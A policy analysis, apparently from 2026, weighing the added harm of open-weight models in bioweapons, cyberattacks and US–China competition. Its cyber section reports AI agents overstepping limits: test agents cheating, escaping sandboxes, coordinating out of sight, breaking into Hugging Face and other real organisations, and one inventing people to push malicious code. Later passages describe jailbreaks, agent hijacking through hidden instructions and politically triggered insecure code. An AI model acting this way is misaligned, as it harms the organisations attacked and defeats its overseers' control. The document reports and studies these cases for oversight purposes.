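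Greenblatt doesn't campaign for release. He says a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and that better access to closed models for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. He advises people worried mainly about takeover not to use their influence to oppose open models at this level. He expects release to become harmful on balance when models can significantly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also when they can speed up research on new biological weapons.

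### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is a model, often trained on data such as genetic sequences, that helps scientists understand or design biological systems. NTIA treated these tools separately from language models because they can produce something new, while language models mostly repeat existing information. Design tools are most relevant to a trained attacker, because a beginner would have trouble judging a tool's designs and even more trouble building them.

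Biological design tools can also be small. NTIA noted in 2024 that design tools with more than 10 billion weights were only beginning to appear, but thought that sufficiently capable ones of any size deserved the same attention as large general models. A rule that covers only models above a certain size could miss the ones most useful for designing a new pathogen. Computing costs keep many people from running K3 privately, but they would hardly matter for a tool with a few billion weights.

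Leaving dangerous data out of training seems to give limited protection. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that a filtered protein model is cheap to retrain. A closed service could at least check who its users are.

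The lag may give no warning either, since scientists may publish a new design tool openly from the start. It is much less clear how much such tools would help an attacker. NTIA raised them as a potential risk but had no trial like Hong and colleagues' to draw on.

### The verdict

The verdict depends on the attacker and on how capable the model is.

| Attacker and aim | Help from the model | Protection lost by publishing weights | Verdict |
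|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur, known pathogen, mid-2025 model | Probably modest | Small | Little added harm of any kind |
| Amateur, known pathogen, model at CB-1 | Possibly large, not measured | Large if the closed service has a strict filter | Harm increased by openness |
| Well-resourced group that can't steal or train a leading model | Significant, in Anthropic's view | Moderate | Harm increased by openness |
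| State programme, novel weapon | Uncertain | Small, since it may steal or train a model | Capability harm |
| Specialist with a design tool | Not measured | Moderate to large | Probably a harm increased by openness |

The row for an amateur with a CB-1 model matters most for a decision about open weights. It supports treating a model that might be at CB-1 differently depending on whether its developer plans to publish the weights, but not restricting every open model, since most are far below that level. A closed model at CB-1 also needs a strict filter, because without one it would give an amateur much the same help as an open model.

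A better trial could overturn this conclusion. It would give one group only the internet, a second the closed service with its normal safeguards, and a third a copy of the same model with the safeguards removed. Their results would give rough estimates of H0, Hc and Ho, respectively. The trial would need many more than 153 people unless success rates rose. If the third group did no better than the first, there would be little reason to restrict open models because of amateurs. If the second group did as well as the third, regulation should be based on capability and cover both open and closed models.

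Stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order would also reduce the harm that openness adds, without anyone having to recall a model. The checks would work against users of open and closed models alike. Greenblatt thinks better screening of orders and customers could eliminate most of the risk from models at the CB-1 level, though not from models that can help with research on new weapons.

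## Applying the test to cyberattacks

Warnings that AI models threaten cybersecurity are usually about a criminal or foreign spy who uses a model to break into a network. Since the summer of 2026, they can also be about a model that breaks in when nobody told it to. This can happen with an agent, a model connected to tools such as a command line or web browser so that it can work through a long task by itself.

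Deliberate attacks and unprompted ones need to be judged separately. Filters on a public service may stop a criminal, but they don't help if the attack comes from an agent that the developer is testing with the filters switched off, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

### How well models attack a network

AISI builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring it to controlling it completely. AISI estimates the full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

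Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A month later, a newer version succeeded in six, Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). It also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones too, which AISI took as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

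When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, four publicly released closed models had already finished The Last Ones, and the best two had done so in six and seven out of ten attempts. K3 finished once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model of the previous month.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of under 1% to about 45%. The interval for a model with six successes is about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap. The step averages are better evidence that K3 was weaker, because they also count the progress made in failed attempts.

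An attacker can also retry after a failure. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds six times in ten needs only three. A run with a closed model cost about $85, and at that price 22 attempts would cost less than $2,000.

However, a real company might notice the first failed attempt. AISI's network has no defenders or security software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, and the designers made sure there is a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

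K3 did much worse at making the tools for a break-in. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reports that the leading American models scored 76.2% on average, against 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is making the target run any code the attacker chooses, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

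So in July, K3 might have been a real help to a gang that had already tricked a water company employee into giving up a password, but probably not to one that had to break into well-tested software.

Open models have improved since then. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open model should match July's best closed scores by February 2027. AISI cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will make jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

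### What a closed service would stop

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards before testing them. The scores therefore show roughly what an attacker could do with a private copy of each model, which is more than a customer of OpenAI's or Anthropic's public service could do. K3 and the American models differ in ability on these tests, but the tests don't measure how much more an attacker could do if a model's weights were published.

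Publishing K3's weights probably added little of this kind of help. In results published four days before the weights were due, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. A gang that paid for Moonshot's service could presumably have got the same help. By publishing the weights, Moonshot mainly gave up the chance to notice the gang and ban it. The value of that chance depends on how closely Moonshot watches its customers.

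Other Chinese open models had similarly weak safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also helps with exploit development. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied when the testers asked again a few times.

The big American services are stricter. The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July would presumably have blocked a criminal who pasted in the same commands. But GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals in 2025 by posing as a security firm.

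Monitoring is more likely to work against such a disguise. A simulated attack on The Last Ones can use tens of millions of tokens, which gives a developer many chances to recognize the work's purpose, though the developer may have only a few hours to act.

Price also matters, because cheaper attacks let a gang try more victims. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The figures were $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $1,000 would buy 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At least part of this difference comes from the developers' pricing rather than from openness. AISI calculated the costs from the prices that developers advertise for their own services, and a closed model would be just as cheap to misuse if its developer charged as little as DeepSeek.

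### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that protect its public services so that it could measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI had not given the agents permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises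 an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, which found that about 1,200 agents used the board.

Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, using login credentials exposed online and previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for other systems. A few agents declined to take part.

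The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checks how a model reached its answer, but OpenAI's version didn't include that check.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May one team inside OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and removed the agents' access, but it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July without understanding how the agents had been cooperating.

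Hugging Face detected the break-in first. A language model that sorts its security alerts flagged a suspicious pattern, and the company shut the intruder out without knowing who it was. To find out what had happened, its staff had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines.

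Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before they need it, but added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

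At that point Hugging Face assumed that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, when it compared credentials its agents had collected with those Hugging Face had already replaced. It disclosed this the next day. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the family of research models and locking away their weights, but it found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

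### Other unprompted attacks

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes. The earliest case dated from April. The models were told to attack fictional targets, but a set-up mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. They used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed, PBS reported.

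Anthropic says the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, had their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that it adds for the public. Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the models behaved differently from one another once there were signs that the targets were real. That suggests differences in training can affect how an agent reacts when a test goes wrong.

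AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, and had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the activity and has found no resulting harm.

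Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are hard to generalise because some agents used what earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent. A configuration error also made the task look unsolvable in some runs, but agents sometimes acted out of bounds even with the right instructions. Anthropic's rate was far lower, at six in 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500), but its figure covers every run it reviewed, while all of AISI's agents had internet access.

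Two more cases became public in August. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by the security company Irregular, because the site happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In the other case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's internal systems.

All of these models were closed. While Washington and Beijing were arguing about whose models the world should use, Chatham House wrote in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that the week's most important news was about what a model did.

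#### Kimi K3 leaves its test

An open model, K3, then appeared to join the list. Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing it on defensive tasks and expected it to have no internet access. But K3 could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it downloaded the test's public files to look for the solutions. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that K3 did not try to breach other companies' websites.

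*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier and AISI disagree about the cause. Frontier had used AISI's free testing software. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said K3's use of the gap suggested that it lacked the internal guardrails of other models. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software.

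Singer concludes more than his evidence supports. K3 used a connection that Frontier had left open by mistake, and it did less damage than closed models with safety training had done in comparable conditions. To show that K3 is less restrained than other models, Frontier would have to put those models in the same environment and count how many used the connection.

Frontier's other argument is better. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the American models were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had lowered, while K3 broke out in the form anyone can download.

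### Where openness matters for unprompted attacks

Unprompted attacks of the kind seen in July are a capability harm. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's network, before any decision about release could have made a difference. A ban on open-weight releases wouldn't have covered the model. The same is true of Anthropic's incidents, and of AISI's, where the testers had privileged access to closed models.

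Better containment and monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both measurements itself after the event. It had also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors may work less well against new kinds of behaviour.

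Openness matters more once someone has discovered the problem. OpenAI locked away its research model and paused some of its training, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious records. If OpenAI had released the research model with open weights, it could only have warned people to stop using it. But the ability to withdraw a model helps only if the developer is ready to use it, and OpenAI let nearly two months of warnings pass.

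The release of a model's weights can't be undone, but this is also less of a problem for accidents than for crime. A criminal will keep the old copy of a model because it is dangerous, while a hospital whose AI agent might attack a supplier has good reason to install a corrected version, provided the hospital hears of the problem and the developer publishes a fix. Some organisations will be slow to update, as they are with ordinary software.

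The larger effect of openness may be on the safeguards an agent starts with. OpenAI and Anthropic had to remove their filters and monitoring to create the July conditions. An open model runs without such protections unless the person running it adds them.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations run agents through a well-protected service, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an unprompted attack. That comes to 0.1 attacks a year. If removing the protection makes an attack 100 times as likely, roughly the ratio that OpenAI reported, the same organisations would cause 10 attacks a year if they ran unprotected open models instead. If 900 of them added equivalent protection, the total would be about 1.1, and the other 100 would cause more than nine tenths of it. All of these numbers except the ratio are invented, but the example suggests that requirements on the organisations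 that deploy agents could prevent most of the extra harm without limiting who may publish weights.

By this test, openness increases the harm from agents that customers run, by an amount that depends on how many customers neglect to add safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. It also expects criminals to copy the method and deliberately use groups of cooperating agents, in which case the attacks would no longer be unprompted.

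### Whether defenders need open models

The Microsoft and Nvidia letter argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a similar lesson from the July attack, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published. His company's experience is the best available evidence for the claim, but it supports a narrower one.

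GLM-5.2 was clearly worse at hacking than the models that had attacked Hugging Face, but that didn't matter because reading 17,000 log entries takes different skills from breaking into a network. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run privately and that wouldn't refuse to process the logs. A rule that held back only open models with the most dangerous abilities would have left GLM-5.2, or a similar model, available for this work.

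The alternative is for closed developers to give vetted defenders a less restricted version of their models. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. The table compares the options for a company in Hugging Face's position.

| What the defender needs | Ordinary closed service | Closed service for vetted defenders | Open weights |
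|---|---|---|---|
| A model that accepts real attack commands | Often blocked | Probably | Yes |
| Attack data and credentials stay in-house | No | Only by special arrangement | Yes, on its own hardware |
| Help within hours of an attack | Yes, if the filters allow it | Only if approved beforehand | Yes, if the model is already set up |
| Criminals don't get the same help | Partly | Mostly | No |

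Vetted access would have solved the problem of refusals if Hugging Face had joined before July, but probably not the problem of confidentiality. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's service, it would have unknowingly sent evidence of the break-in to the company whose agents were responsible. OpenAI has cooperated since, but a victim may reasonably want to investigate without relying on a supplier that could turn out to be involved.

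Vetting also leaves out some defenders. A large company can apply and wait, but the small firm that maintains the water company's pumps may not know such a programme exists, and a defender abroad can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Open weights don't fully help the small firm either. One reader of Hugging Face's account asked whether a business without expensive hardware could do the same analysis with a much smaller model. If not, the business will have to send its data to a hosting company.

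Vetted access has the stronger record for finding flaws before attackers do, because defenders got Mythos Preview months before any open model could match it. If Anthropic had published the weights instead, many more defenders could have used the model, but so could every criminal with enough computing power. Some defences don't need a model. In AISI's incident, a software maintainer stopped the worst attack by looking at suspicious code and rejecting it.

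Whether openness helps on balance depends on two differences. Open weights reduce expected harm compared with closed access if

extra harm that defenders prevent > extra harm that attackers cause

where "extra" means over and above what each side would do with closed access, including any programme for vetted defenders. Take an expected harm of 10 without the model, and suppose that with open weights attackers add 6 and defenders remove 5, for a total of 11. If the model is closed, attackers add 2, and a good programme for vetted defenders removes 3, for a total of 9. Closed access is then safer, although defenders get less out of it. If the programme is so slow or selective that it removes only 0.5, the total with closed access is 11.5, and publishing the weights would be the safer choice.

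With these invented numbers, the quality of the programme determines the result, and a government can influence that quality. If a developer wants its closed model treated as the safer option, the government could ask it to approve defenders quickly, include small organisations, and offer a way to keep attack data private. The Hugging Face case is a good reason to keep open models of GLM-5.2's ability available, but it gives little support for publishing a model that is much better at attacking networks than existing open ones.

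### The verdict on deliberate attacks

The table assumes a capable model and a reasonably good programme for giving vetted defenders access to it. If defenders had no such access, openness would look better in every row.

| Attacker | Closed service it could otherwise use | Protection lost by publishing weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that can train or steal a comparable model | Doesn't need one | Small | Capability harm |
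| State-backed group such as GTG-1002 | Strict filters and active monitoring | Moderate | Harm increased by openness |
| Criminal gang with competent programmers | Strict filters and active monitoring | Moderate | Harm increased by openness |
| The same gang | Weak safeguards, like K3's | Small | Capability harm |

The two rows for the gang show a gap in a rule that covers only open weights. A developer could comply by keeping its model closed and doing nothing else, and the gang would get almost the same help through the service. To protect the water company from models whose developers aren't already careful, the rule would also need to require working safeguards from closed services.

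The "moderate" ratings are the least certain and could move in either direction. No one has published a test in which the same attackers try The Last Ones twice, once through a closed service with its safeguards on and once with a private copy of the same model. AISI already has the network, and developers already let it switch off their filters, so the test would mostly require leaving the filters on for half the runs and letting testers disguise their requests as GTG-1002 did.

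## Rival states and Chinese-made models

Someone who wants to restrict open weights because of China may have any of four dangers in mind:

- China builds more powerful AI than the United States has.
- China's army adapts models that American companies have published.
- Chinese companies copy the abilities of American closed models.
- American organisations fill their systems with Chinese-made models that are insecure, biased or hard to replace.

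In July 2026 US officials were considering a ban on American use of Chinese open-weight models, which would directly affect only the last of these. The fullest case for restrictions is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen complain about both copying and the Chinese models themselves, and the two complaints require different remedies.

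### A rival with stronger models

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model for the Chinese army that is better than any American model. The army has the model whether or not the laboratory also publishes the weights, so Ho − Hc is about zero. Amodei made this point in July, and the comparison supports him. The danger comes from who controls the model combined with how good it is, so this is an origin harm.

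Openness might still affect how quickly China gets there. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Chinese laboratories publishing capable models every few months, with each generation building on the one before. Laboratories that share their weights can avoid repeating one another's work. But American laboratories can study the same releases, and CAISI can test a published Chinese model on its own machines, which it can't do with a secret one. Nobody seems to have measured whether China gains or loses from this on balance. Either way, a rule about what American companies may download wouldn't change what Chinese laboratories learn from each other.

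Chips and data matter more. Amodei argues in his post for Anthropic that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States without American ones. The Decoder reports that Kratsios alleged Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. American companies may be supplying training data too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite, but don't present as confirmed, a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. If that is roughly right, a government worried about Chinese capability could restrict those sales before it restricts model downloads.

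### American weights in a rival's army

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its July 2024 report, explains how a rival could benefit from American open models. Many of these models were then more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A rival could download one instead of training its own, and spend the money it saved on other things. Its army could run the model on machines with no outside connection, for work such as recognising targets or coordinating drones, without the American developer knowing. The rival would also need fewer advanced chips, which would weaken American chip controls.

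In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them on a private copy. Outsiders found out because the researchers published a paper. The paper shows that military researchers thought American weights were worth adapting, though not that the army used the tool.

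A closed American service would have suited such work poorly, because the researchers would have had to send military questions to an American company. So openness probably made some difference in 2024, though NTIA said the size of that difference was unknown. NTIA also noted that state-backed hackers had used OpenAI's closed models, which suggests that a rival may use closed models even when open ones are available.

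China now has strong models of its own, and its army gains ability from American weights only if they are better than what it can get at home:

gain = max(0, A − C)

Here A is the ability of the best American open-weight model and C is the ability of the best Chinese model the army can use. On Raschka's index in early December 2026, A was 323 and C was at least 337, so the gain in general ability was zero. C would be higher if the army had an unpublished model. An American model could still be better at a particular military task, which a general index wouldn't show.

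A rival state would gain a lot if an American company published the weights of one of its best closed models. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Publishing weights therefore increases the harm from rival states' military use of American models, but the increase is almost nothing for today's open models and could be considerable for the closed ones.

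In their first group of recommendations, the committees call for building an American alternative to Chinese open models. If that model attracts customers by being much more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's army can download it too. An American model of about the same ability, but cheaper or easier to use, would avoid most of this problem. NTIA thought widely used American open models would strengthen alliances and help the United States set international norms, and those benefits don't require a model far ahead of China's.

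### Copying closed models through their own service

The NSA, CISA and FBI have now backed Kratsios' accusation against Moonshot. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), they say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

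American developers restrict access from China, so the companies go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their own developers. If an American developer blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. They also collect the American models' written reasoning, which gives their own models more to learn from than answers alone.

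The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The public evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that distillation happened. Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the 550 billion used to train even the small *Deep Ignorance* models, so the claim depends on how valuable those tokens were. Some of the dates also don't work as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

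Yusuf Mahmood told the House China committee in April that Chinese companies were running an illicit, state-backed campaign, and that what they steal directly feeds China's economy and military. In his written testimony, he put China's best models about seven months behind America's. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, stopping it would widen that gap. Amodei doubts that distillation can help China fully catch up with the United States, but he thinks it can bring China within a few months, with far less computing than training from scratch would take.

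This copying doesn't depend on open weights, since Fable 5 is closed. Distillation is another leak in closed access, like the theft of weights, and the harm it does belongs in Hc. But the leak is only partial. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, Moonshot could have had the whole model without trying to reconstruct it from its answers. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could run privately, without any developer seeing its requests.

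By publishing K3's weights, Moonshot passed whatever it had learned from Fable 5 to everyone who downloads them, including people Anthropic would have banned. Openness increased the harm, but the transfer from Anthropic to Moonshot had already happened before Moonshot released K3.

The remedies for the transfer are also different. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' advice that developers verify identities more strictly and look for accounts that run around the clock or use far more than a normal subscriber. Developers can also give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or send their requests to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and might not realise it.

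An April 2026 bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill is better targeted than a ban on downloads because it would also apply to a company that keeps its copied model private.

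### What the House committees found

The committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models. Their case studies were the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

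DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. One is part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could drop most of the others almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures don't capture most of their use of Chinese models. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees didn't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

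Use of this kind seems to be common. The committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year from the leading site for open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August, 60% of American traffic there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

The committees give price as a major reason, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A year earlier, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported almost the opposite, that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results. The committees compare the price per token, whereas CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them. But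 Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* points out that CAISI compared the large DeepSeek V3.1 with only one American model, the much smaller GPT-5-mini. Companies that have tried both kinds of model on their own work probably have a better idea of the cost than they could get from either figure.

### Which dangers come with a Chinese model

#### Data sent to China

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This danger comes from DeepSeek's hosted service, not from weights that a company runs on its own computers.

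The committees accept this distinction, saying that running the models in the United States, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A rule that banned Chinese downloads but allowed Chinese services would therefore increase that risk.

Running a model locally isn't a complete safeguard. An agent with internet access could still leak data by mistake or because an outsider manipulated it. Some file formats for weights can also contain hidden code. DoorDash told the committees that it allows only secure file formats, checks that nobody has altered the files, and treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted.

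#### Hijacked agents

An outsider can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. If an agent at a water company follows those instructions, it might send the company's passwords to the outsider.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones in 2025. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent scam emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Cybernews reports that attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send scam emails in 48% of cases and never succeeded with GPT-5. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

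Openness probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones. The American models complied with 5 to 12% of jailbroken requests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. One of the four American models evaluated, gpt-oss, is open. If its result falls in that range, an open American model resisted jailbreaks about as well as closed ones, and the difference comes from how DeepSeek trains its models. Comparing gpt-oss and DeepSeek separately would be the cleanest test of whether a model's origin matters, because both are open.

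But "Chinese" is too broad a label for the problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. American models are vulnerable too. In a larger exercise, CAISI examined more than 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. The sender of the malicious email may have no connection to China, so the water company needs to know how well a particular model resists hijacking, which it can find out by testing the model.

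Agents running on both Chinese and American models have broken rules unprompted. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. That count can't show that Chinese models behave worse than American ones, because it covers only Chinese models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to, but OpenAI's agents did worse in July.

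#### Insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a problem that does seem to be connected to Chinese politics. Researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied a line unrelated to the task, which might say that the customer was a bank or was based in Tibet. They tried 121 versions of the line five times with each task, sending 30,250 prompts to each model they tested. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

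With no extra line in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The researchers then asked for a complete app for a Uyghur group, and R1 left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrators' page. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for football fans had much milder flaws.

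Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of choosing its most striking result. His suspicion is reasonable. CrowdStrike generated 250 programs with each version of the line, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Even if none of the 121 versions had an effect, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one scored this badly, assuming the answers are independent. The pattern across versions is better evidence than this single result. CrowdStrike found several statistically significant effects, and the lines that made the code significantly worse included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

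CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It thinks it more likely that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected its code. That would still be an origin harm, because DeepSeek trained the model under Chinese rules on political content. The harm would be small for most American companies, since a company that never mentions Tibet would get vulnerable code 19% of the time, compared with 16% from a Western open model in the same tests.

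#### Hidden behaviour

CrowdStrike's study also shows how hard it is to find deliberately hidden behaviour. Reading R1's 671 billion weights doesn't reveal that the word "Tibet" makes its code worse, so the researchers found the effect by guessing possible triggers and sending thousands of prompts. They acknowledged that political triggers were fairly easy to anticipate, but a deliberate saboteur would choose one nobody would think of. CrowdStrike tried 121 lines, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word triggers.

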